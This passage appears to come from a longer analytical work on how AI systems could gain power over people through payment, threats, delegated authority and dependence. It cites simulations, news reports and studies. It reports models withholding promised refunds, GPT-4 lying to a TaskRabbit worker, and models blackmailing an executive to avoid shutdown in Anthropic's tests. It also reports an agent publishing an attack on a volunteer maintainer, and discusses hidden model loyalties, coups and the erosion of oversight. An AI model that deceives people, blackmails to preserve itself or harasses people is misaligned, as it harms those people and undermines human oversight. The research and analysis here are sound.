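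More capable models seem to earn more money when their access stays the same. In a simulation by Andon Labs, each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a year. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average in early 2026, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. Claude reached that total partly by promising refunds that it never paid. This modestly supports Bostrom's claim that a more capable system can acquire more assets, though a real customer could have complained to a bank or a court. Anthropic treats earning and self-improvement as separate abilities, and writes that an AI with both would be "a striking new actor in economic and political life".

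### AI agents that hire people

The best-known early case is from 2023, when testers reported that GPT-4 got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off websites. The model claimed to have poor eyesight. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and operated it for the model.

The clearest real case of an AI hiring people is Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026 and is run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and instructions to make a profit. According to The Indian Express' *AI hiring humans?*, within five minutes Luna had written a job description, posted it on several sites and uploaded the company's incorporation papers to prove the business existed. It interviewed applicants by phone and chose two. Luna sometimes told applicants it was an AI only if they asked.

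These people got jobs, but Andon Labs supplied nearly everything that the law requires of an employer. It owns the company, signed the lease and formally employs the staff, with guaranteed pay. Moneywise reports that Andon Labs' own staff still approve significant purchases, although its co-founder Lukas Petersson has described its businesses as having no human decision-makers.

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had lost track of the attendance policy it had written. According to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026), Andon Labs told Luna to search its memory for the policy and then assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal. According to Business Today's *AI boss fires human employee after repeated lateness*, it also offered a final warning and a two-week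 improvement plan as an alternative. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and held the final conversation.

Luna had some influence over what happened to the worker, but used it only after a person told Luna to look. It was still passive in July, when it was running on a newer model, Claude Fable 5. An employee warned of a half-hour delay and then opened the shop 91 minutes late. News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026) reports that Luna recorded this as "no issue". The shop had not made a profit by August, and Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for it except to market Andon Labs.

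RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is meant to let AI agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 of its listings that month. Ninety-nine had been posted through channels meant for software, though a person may have been directing the software. The 303 listings had drawn 50,953 applications, so plenty of people were willing to do the work.

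There was much less evidence that anyone got paid. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no position filled. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page, as a listing required, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) describes a reporter having the same experience.

By the end of May, people still appeared to be doing most of the hiring. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 advertised tasks. The requester was labelled as human in 676 of them and as an agent or bot in 72. Users or the website supply these labels, so they may be wrong, and the 72 tasks came from only 20 account names. A requester who can't visit might check the work by asking for evidence. About 37% of all the tasks required a photo, and 31% required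 proof of identity.

A more capable agent could write clearer listings and notice a faked photo, but those skills wouldn't help much if it had no money to offer. Few agents on the site seem to have had both money and a reason to spend it.

### When payment gives power

Any offer that works counts as power by Dahl's measure. But an agent that pays a worker can demand little else if the worker has a similar job to go to. Suppose the agent pays $25 an hour. If the worker could earn $24 elsewhere, losing the job costs $1 an hour, and the agent can't demand anything the worker would pay more than that to avoid. If the alternative is worth only $5, the agent can impose conditions the worker would pay up to $20 an hour to avoid, such as unpaid overtime or constant surveillance.

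Paying people gives an agent power over them to the extent that they depend on the pay, as in Emerson's account. An agent can increase this power by offering more, which takes money, or by reducing workers' alternatives, for example by buying up other employers. A dull agent may have much more power over someone whose rent is due tomorrow than a brilliant agent has over a worker with many good offers. On RentAHuman, many applicants compete for few jobs, which favours the people or agents who hire. At Andon Market, guaranteed pay and legal protections limit what Luna can do to the staff.

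### Trade or seizure

A much stronger system might not bother to pay. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), by the economist Henry Thompson, considers a misaligned AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc, which people own, to make paperclips.

In his first case, people can punish theft. The AI would rather steal zinc than buy it, but would rather buy it than be punished. People will punish a theft only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft itself. If they lose 10 from a theft and 4 from punishing it, they will punish, and the AI expects this and buys. If the AI improves itself until they would lose 15 from punishing it, they will let a theft pass, so the AI steals, even though its goal hasn't changed.

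Next, Thompson supposes that nobody can punish the AI, but that people can move to the territory of a rival AI. Taking everything then drives them away. In a third case they can't leave, but they produce less after losing everything. The same condition covers both. Let S be what the AI gets in the first year by taking everything, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets every year by taking only part. As with γ in Turner's theorem, next year's zinc counts δ (delta) times as much as this year's. Taking part every year is at least as good when

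T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 100, s = 10 and T = 40, δ must be at least 60/90, or about 0.67. An AI that values next year's zinc at more than two-thirds of this year's will leave people enough to keep them working. The AI never pays them, whether or not it meets this threshold. Thompson calls an AI that meets it a rational autocrat, and acknowledges that the same reasoning applies to a slave-owner who feeds slaves well to keep them productive.

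His last case gives the AI only one chance to take anything, so it has no reason to leave anything behind. People respond by producing only what they need themselves. That leaves almost nothing to steal, so a sufficiently patient AI will pay in advance for zinc that people haven't produced yet. But the model treats humanity as one producer. Real producers would all have to limit their output together, and each would be tempted to make a little extra and hide it.

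Thompson concludes that full-scale theft occurs only if people can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. He expects a digital mind to be patient because it has no natural lifespan. But an AI system that expects its developer to replace it soon may be impatient, even if it could run for centuries.

The model also assumes that human work remains worth having. If the AI could use the same land and electricity to produce 60 units a year with its own machines, it would have no reason to leave people there and collect 40 by taxing them. Thompson answers that, because of comparative advantage, even an AI that is better at everything may do best to leave the simple jobs to people and concentrate on the hard ones. But horses could still do simple jobs after farmers bought tractors, and many weren't worth their feed. Self-improvement would presumably raise what the AI can produce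 by itself, so this argument for trade gets weaker as the AI gets more capable.

Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argued in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024) that AI systems would have more reason to trade if the law let them own what they earn and enforce contracts, and that giving them these rights would make people safer. It would also remove one of the obstacles that now keep AI systems from accumulating wealth.

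### What makes a threat work

A threat can be cheaper than payment, because a threatener whose victim gives in may not have to do anything. For a threat to work, the threatener must be able to carry it out, and the victim must believe that this will happen if they refuse and won't happen if they give in. Claudius didn't meet the first condition when it heard about shoplifters and proposed to message them demanding payment, because it didn't know who they were.

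People tend to overlook the promise to stop. Let D be the harm that the threatener can do, X the cost of giving in, p the chance of suffering the harm after refusing, and q the chance of suffering it anyway after giving in. Giving in makes sense when

X < (p − q)D.

Suppose the threatened damage (D) is $100,000 and the probability that it happens is 0.8 if the victim refuses to pay (p). If paying lowers that probability to 0.1 (q), the victim should pay up to $70,000. If paying lowers it only to 0.7, the victim should pay no more than $10,000.

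Greater ability could raise D by uncovering worse secrets, and raise p by making the threat more convincing, but it does less to lower q. A blackmailer can keep a copy of a secret and demand payment again later. If the blackmailer is an AI system with many copies, one copy's promise may not bind the others. An AI system might one day be able to prove that it had deleted a file everywhere, but today nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights what it will do next.

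### Blackmail in a fictional company

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested whether models would make threats. In the main experiment, a model controlled a fictional company's email system and had the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness. The model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. that day and was having an affair.

The study tested 16 models from several companies, and many threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the scenario. In a simplified version, o3 blackmailed him in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict over goals, none of the models blackmailed him.

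Critics objected that the story practically invited blackmail. The emails were few and contained little besides the affair, the deadline was hours away, and the researchers had deliberately closed off gentler options. A model trained on fiction might have been continuing the plot. Anthropic acknowledged much of this and said it knew of no such behaviour in real use. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute criticised research on AI scheming more generally. They compared it with the overexcited ape-language studies of the 1970s, in which researchers relied heavily on anecdotes and read human motives into what the animals did.

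When Claude Opus 4 stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real, it blackmailed in 55% of runs, compared with 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the critics' view that the models were only playing along, since in that case we would expect more blackmail when the model said it was in a test. However, what a model writes about its situation may not reflect how it is treating it.

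No Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in this test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Anthropic credits training that includes reasons for good behaviour as well as examples of it. These models are also better at recognizing tests, so a score of zero is weaker evidence of how they would behave outside one. Still, they are considerably more capable than Claude Opus 4 and blackmail less, which suggests that training matters more here than general ability.

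The experiments measured whether models would make a threat, and the executive was a fictional character who never had to decide how to respond. A real executive might have confessed to his wife, called the police or shut the model down. The model's leverage also came entirely from its access to the company's email, which the researchers had given it.

### An attack on a volunteer

In February 2026, an AI agent targeted a real person, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used free program for drawing graphs. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, had submitted a change meant to make part of the program faster. Shambaugh rejected it because the project requires a person to take responsibility for AI-written code and had set that task aside for human newcomers.

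The agent looked into his past work and published a blog post that accused him of prejudice and of guarding his territory out of insecurity. It linked to the post in the project's discussion. Other maintainers supported him, and the agent later published an apology. The change was not merged.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously some days later. The operator described the agent as a kind of social experiment, and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it appeared. But the agent ran with a file of personality instructions, which included having strong opinions and not backing down. Agents of this type can edit that file, so it may have written some of the lines itself. Because the operator is anonymous, outsiders can't fully check this account. The operator clearly did supply a computer, the accounts, and the freedom to publish without asking.

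The post was a poorly designed threat because it punished a refusal that had already happened and offered Shambaugh no clear way to end the punishment. It may have worked better as a warning to other maintainers. It also did some damage to Shambaugh's reputation among strangers, and he had no say in that. He estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side.

Better writing or research might have made the attack hurt more. But Shambaugh had little to lose by standing firm, because his fellow maintainers agreed with him and nothing in his past embarrassed him. A more capable agent could have searched for a maintainer with something to hide.

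## Authority and dependence: power that people hand over

Paying or threatening people one at a time limits how many an agent can influence. Governments direct millions of people, most of whom they could never pay or punish individually. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the philosopher David Hume asked how a few rulers can govern the many when the governed are always stronger. He answered that rulers have nothing to support them "but opinion". He thought people obey because they believe the government benefits them, believe it has a right to its power, or respect existing rights to property.

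Hume treated money and fear as secondary to opinion as sources of a ruler's power. A tyrant by himself can hurt only the people near him. Everyone else fears him because they expect his soldiers to obey, and the soldiers need their own reason to obey. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion".

When Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops seized Berlin in March 1920, the central bank refused him money, many civil servants ignored his orders, and a general strike cut off the city's water, gas and electricity. He gave up within a week.

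A newly improved AI system would start with less than Kapp, who had troops. Suppose that over a weekend a laboratory's model becomes better at planning than any person. On Monday the engineers at the power station still take orders from the same managers as on Friday. The model can try to persuade, pay or threaten the engineers, or impersonate a manager, but its improvement has not made them think it has a right to command them.

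Automation could remove this limit. Suppose that a coup needs 50 officers and officials, and that each independently has a 5% chance of refusing. The chance that none of them refuses is 0.95^50, or about 8%. If one AI model with the same 5% chance of refusing did the work of 45 of them, the plotters would need only five people and the model, and the chance of no refusals would rise to 0.95^6, or about 74%.

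Real officers don't decide independently, since people find it easier to refuse when others do. Copies of one model would probably all obey or all refuse, so how its developer trained it could matter more than any one soldier's conscience. If the model reliably refused, that refusal alone would stop this coup.

### Coups by the people who command the AI

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, developed this worry in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

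- Open loyalty: a head of state or company chief fills the armed forces or the administration with AI systems that obey him personally instead of the law.
- Secret loyalty: someone at an AI company builds a hidden allegiance into a model, and other people deploy it without knowing. If the model helps to design its successors, it can pass the allegiance on, perhaps as far as the systems that run an army.
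- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons, planning or persuasion.

In all of these cases, people gain the power and the AI follows their orders. Self-improvement would make some of these cases more likely. A company that automated its research could get far ahead of its rivals, with few human staff left to notice what its leader was doing. But a president could fill the ministries with obedient software even if that software never improved.

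Such a president would still depend on his guards. In AD 193, Rome's Praetorian Guard murdered the emperor and sold the throne to the highest bidder. If AI systems ran the guard and turned out to be misaligned, they could do something similar, using weapons that people had given them.

Davidson and his colleagues want independent auditors to check models for hidden loyalties, several parties to share access to the most capable systems, and developers to train models to refuse to help with coups. But a model that can refuse its commander has a veto over him, which is a form of power over a person. Citizens may well prefer that to a model that obeys every order, but somebody then has to decide which orders it should refuse.

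### Losing influence without a coup

People might also lose their influence without anyone trying to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human labour and thought to function. That need is a less visible means of control than voting or shopping, and we have never seen how these systems behave without it.

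They start with the economy, where the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies replace workers with AI, which they can copy at once and which faces fewer rules than employment does. Companies that keep people in every decision lose business to those that don't.
2. Employers and students stop investing in skills that AI may soon have, which makes people still less competitive.
3. Wages shrink. They make up about 60% of American national output, and they pay for much of the household spending that now accounts for about 70% of it.
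4. Businesses produce what paying customers want, and more of those customers are other businesses and AI systems.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose output grows from 100 to 400 while household spending falls from 70% of it to 35%. Households then buy twice as much, 140 instead of 70, but they direct a much smaller share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until some people can't afford necessities.

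Culture has also depended on people. A song, a religion or a political idea needed people to repeat it, so an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful idea can survive without healthy human communities. Kulveit's group give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, later models learned from those posts, and a few lines of prompting can now produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, but the pattern spread partly because it was easy for machines to reproduce.

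States depend on their citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future state funded by AI profits with today's oil states, which often give citizens less say because they don't depend on taxing them. Police and soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and officials can use discretion when a rule would have a cruel result. A government that automated these jobs would lose those checks, even if elections continued. Ministers might still sign the laws, but they would rely on AI to draft and explain them.

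A healthy state could try to correct a bad economy, for instance by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them, so this would move the problem from the economy to politics. Companies that profit from AI would also have money to lobby against the tax.

The argument assumes that AI becomes a good substitute for most human work. It doesn't require recursive self-improvement, a sudden jump in ability, or the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. People could lose control of a market or a bureaucracy even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked. No single system would have to gain that control, so there may be nobody in charge.

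### Owners, voters and resistance

AI systems can't own anything at present, so the money that stops going to workers would go to the owners of AI companies, who are people or funds that invest for people. This looks more like some people gaining power over others than humanity losing power. The authors reply that owners will also hand their decisions to AI, because the business will become too fast and complicated for them. That may happen, but an owner who delegates can usually still sell the company, dismiss its managers or change its aims.

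The comparison with oil states also has an exception. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Perhaps strong institutions survive if they exist before the money arrives. Norway is only a partial test, though, because Norwegians still staff their own ministries, police and army.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. People in them slide towards catastrophe without organizing, striking or changing their minds. He points out that people respond to expectations as well as events. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, fear of powerful AI could produce bans or violent conflict before the AI exists. Jedlička calls a break of this kind a social singularity.

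Events in 2026 give Jedlička some support. Local residents got data centres cancelled, and members of Congress promoted a law for switching off AI. Kulveit's group considered that people might notice and resist, but answered that a country or company that holds back will lose to one that doesn't, and that people will find it harder to organize once AI shapes what they read. Resistance therefore has to succeed in enough places at once, or the work moves elsewhere. Jedlička's objection makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show which side would win the conflict.

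### Whether anyone can supervise a much faster system

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Control Inversion* (2025) that superintelligent agents would "absorb power, not grant it". In his view, people meaningfully control a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down. He gives three reasons why they couldn't do this with a superintelligence. If its goals differed from theirs, people would have to outmanoeuvre a faster and better strategist. Even if it were obedient, they couldn't follow what it was doing well enough to give useful orders. And competition would push companies and governments to hand over more decisions either way.

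One argument is that even an obedient system can gain power when people can't check most of its decisions. An official might supervise a system that makes 10,000 decisions a day. If she needs ten minutes to check each one, she can check 48 in an eight-hour day, or less than half a per cent. She still has the legal authority to overrule any of them, but the system in effect settles the ones she doesn't check.

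Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and organizations to keep control of AI, and they don't think this requires a person to check every decision. In *AI as Normal Technology* they predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers moved from manual work to minding machines. They recommend methods that engineers already use, such as audits, automatic cut-offs and giving a system only the permissions it needs. They also think businesses will want these controls, because poorly controlled AI makes too many expensive mistakes.

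Both sides are partly right, because sampling lets the official catch common faults quickly while reading very little, but it usually misses rare ones. If 1% of the system's decisions are wrong, her 48 daily checks have about a 38% chance of including an error, and the 240 checks she makes in a five-day week have about a 91% chance. If only one decision in 10,000 is wrong, the weekly chance falls to about 2%. That is acceptable for parking permits, but not if the rare error is an order to open a dam. She must also recognize an error when she sees it, and Aguirre would deny that she could do so if the system were far more intelligent than she is.

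His argument depends more on self-improvement than Kulveit's does, because it concerns systems that people can't understand. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such systems will arrive soon or escape external limits. Their methods seem likely to work for ordinary software if organizations use them.

### Whose influence is it?

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems already act as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, states and businesses. They sort power into five kinds. The first three columns below draw on their account, and the last names whoever can normally change the result:

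| Kind of power | What it governs | Where AI already has influence | Who can change the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | Money, jobs and resources | Screening job applicants and loan requests | Employers and banks |
| Epistemic | What people treat as fact | Ranking search results, flagging payments as fraud | Search companies and banks |
| Narrative | How people interpret facts | Choosing posts and videos, acting as companions | Platforms and chatbot companies |
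| Authoritative | Decisions that people accept as legitimate | Approving or refusing benefit claims | Government agencies |
| Physical | Movement and force | Steering driverless cars, supplying data for weapons targeting | Car operators and armed forces |

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues think AI's influence is most obvious over facts and narratives. They count something as an actor if others must arrange their behaviour around it, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily bypass it. A traffic light seems to pass this test, since drivers stop when it turns red and can't overrule it. Yet we would normally say the council that installed the light, rather than the light itself, has power over the drivers.

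We can separate a system's influence from its owner's by asking what would happen if the owner wanted a different result. A bank that wants its fraud software to freeze fewer accounts can change a setting, so the bank holds most of the power over customers. If the bank couldn't tell what the software was doing, or couldn't run without it, more of the influence would belong to the software. If the software also acted to keep the bank ignorant or dependent, it would be using power of its own.

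Britain's 2020 exam results show how quickly an owner can take a decision back from a system. After the pandemic closed schools, the government used a statistical formula to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The formula lowered almost 40% of the grades that teachers in England had proposed. Students protested, and four days after the results came out the government returned to the teachers' grades. Ministers had to apologize and promise to do better. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues conclude that such systems get their legitimacy from the institutions that use them and can't restore it when it is lost.

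Reversals aren't always so simple. According to the same paper, software at Britain's welfare department flagged about 200,000 legitimate claims as possible fraud, and claimants had no meaningful way to contest this because frontline staff were relying on the software too. The department paused parts of the system after public criticism, so its managers still had power over it, but the frontline staff apparently had very little.

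None of these systems had improved itself, and the exam formula was simple compared with a language model. They affected so many people because a government had decided to use them.

### What people hand to a chatbot

People also delegate decisions in private. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had co-written *Gradual Disempowerment*. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. To protect privacy, they had Claude models rate the conversations.

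Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two kinds were rarer. But at 100 million conversations a day, a number the researchers chose for illustration, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and less than 1% of conversations about software.

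Some users asked Claude what to say to a partner, sent its words unchanged and came back for the next message. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. This resembles what Weber meant by *Herrschaft* (authority), since these users followed instructions because of who gave them. But they had given Claude that authority themselves and could take it back by closing the chat window.

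Conversations with the potential for harm don't always cause it. Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on a distorted belief in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that they had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some users in the second group had sent messages that Claude drafted and immediately regretted it, with complaints such as "it wasn't me".

These numbers are probably too low, because people who regret something don't always return to tell a chatbot. The raters also make mistakes, although over 95% of their ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. The researchers saw only single conversations with one company's product.

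In a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise roughly coincided with the release of new Claude models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models caused it or whether more vulnerable people had started using Claude or sending ratings. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The exceptions were mostly conversations in which they expressed regret.

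Companies use such ratings in training, so a self-improvement loop that raised a model's ratings could also make it more likely to tell people what to do, even without any plan to control them. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers in training and found that it neither encouraged nor discouraged this behaviour much.

Users' dependence on a chatbot can also affect the company that owns it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers.

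By Dahl's measure, the protesters had power over OpenAI, because they got the company to do something it otherwise wouldn't have done. GPT-4o was the reason for the protest, but nothing suggests that it was trying to cause one. Attached users would be very useful to a system that was trying to avoid replacement, and it wouldn't need to be especially intelligent to have them, since these users preferred GPT-4o to the more capable GPT-5.

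OpenAI could still remove the model these users depended on. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day, and this time it went ahead despite the protests.

### Whether people still check the work

Supervision works only if people check what the AI does. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 recruiters to assess 44 job applications each with help from an AI. Recruiters given a very good AI put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those given a weaker one. A 2025 survey of 319 office workers by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking when they used it. The survey is weaker evidence than the experiment because it shows only a correlation between self-reports.

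As programmers gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to change how they supervise it as well as how much. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They may have been watching for trouble instead of approving each step in advance, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

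Mistakes in work done with AI sometimes go unnoticed. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte refunded part of its fee to the Australian government for a report that it had prepared partly with AI and that contained invented references. Both the firm and the government department had accepted the report, and a university researcher found the errors after it was published.

A sensible manager may stop checking a system's work because the system has improved. Suppose that checking a document costs $5 and that an uncaught error costs $200. If 5% of documents contain an error, a check saves $10 on average, which is more than it costs. If the system improves until only 1% do, a check saves only $2, so the manager drops it. This is reasonable when errors are accidental, but if a later version started to insert false statements on purpose, nobody would be reading the documents to catch them.

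### What faster improvement would add

People can hand authority to an AI system that doesn't improve itself, but faster improvement would leave them less time to notice a mistake and reverse it. Suppose a public inquiry into a government's AI system takes a year. If the supplier replaces the system every two years, the inquiry will probably report on the version in use. If the supplier replaces it every two months, the findings will describe a version six generations old, and the supplier can say that it has already fixed the problems. METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier suggests that the gap between the version examined and the version in use could grow, though customers don't always adopt new versions faster when a laboratory speeds up.

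Taking authority back from a system also requires a fallback. The British government could abandon its exam formula in four days because teachers had already proposed grades. If an office automates its work and each year loses 20% of its remaining staff who know the old procedures, about 33% of them are left after five years. A system that does the job well for those five years becomes hard to remove, even if nobody intended that. Faster improvement could make these staff leave sooner, by making it cheaper to automate everything at once than one task at a time.

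Rapid improvement might also make organizations more cautious. A hospital may not want to rebuild its procedures around a system that will behave differently next month. Better AI can also help auditors as well as the systems they audit. But a hospital can wait only as long as its rivals and insurers let it, and meanwhile it has to keep paying people who can run the wards without the system.
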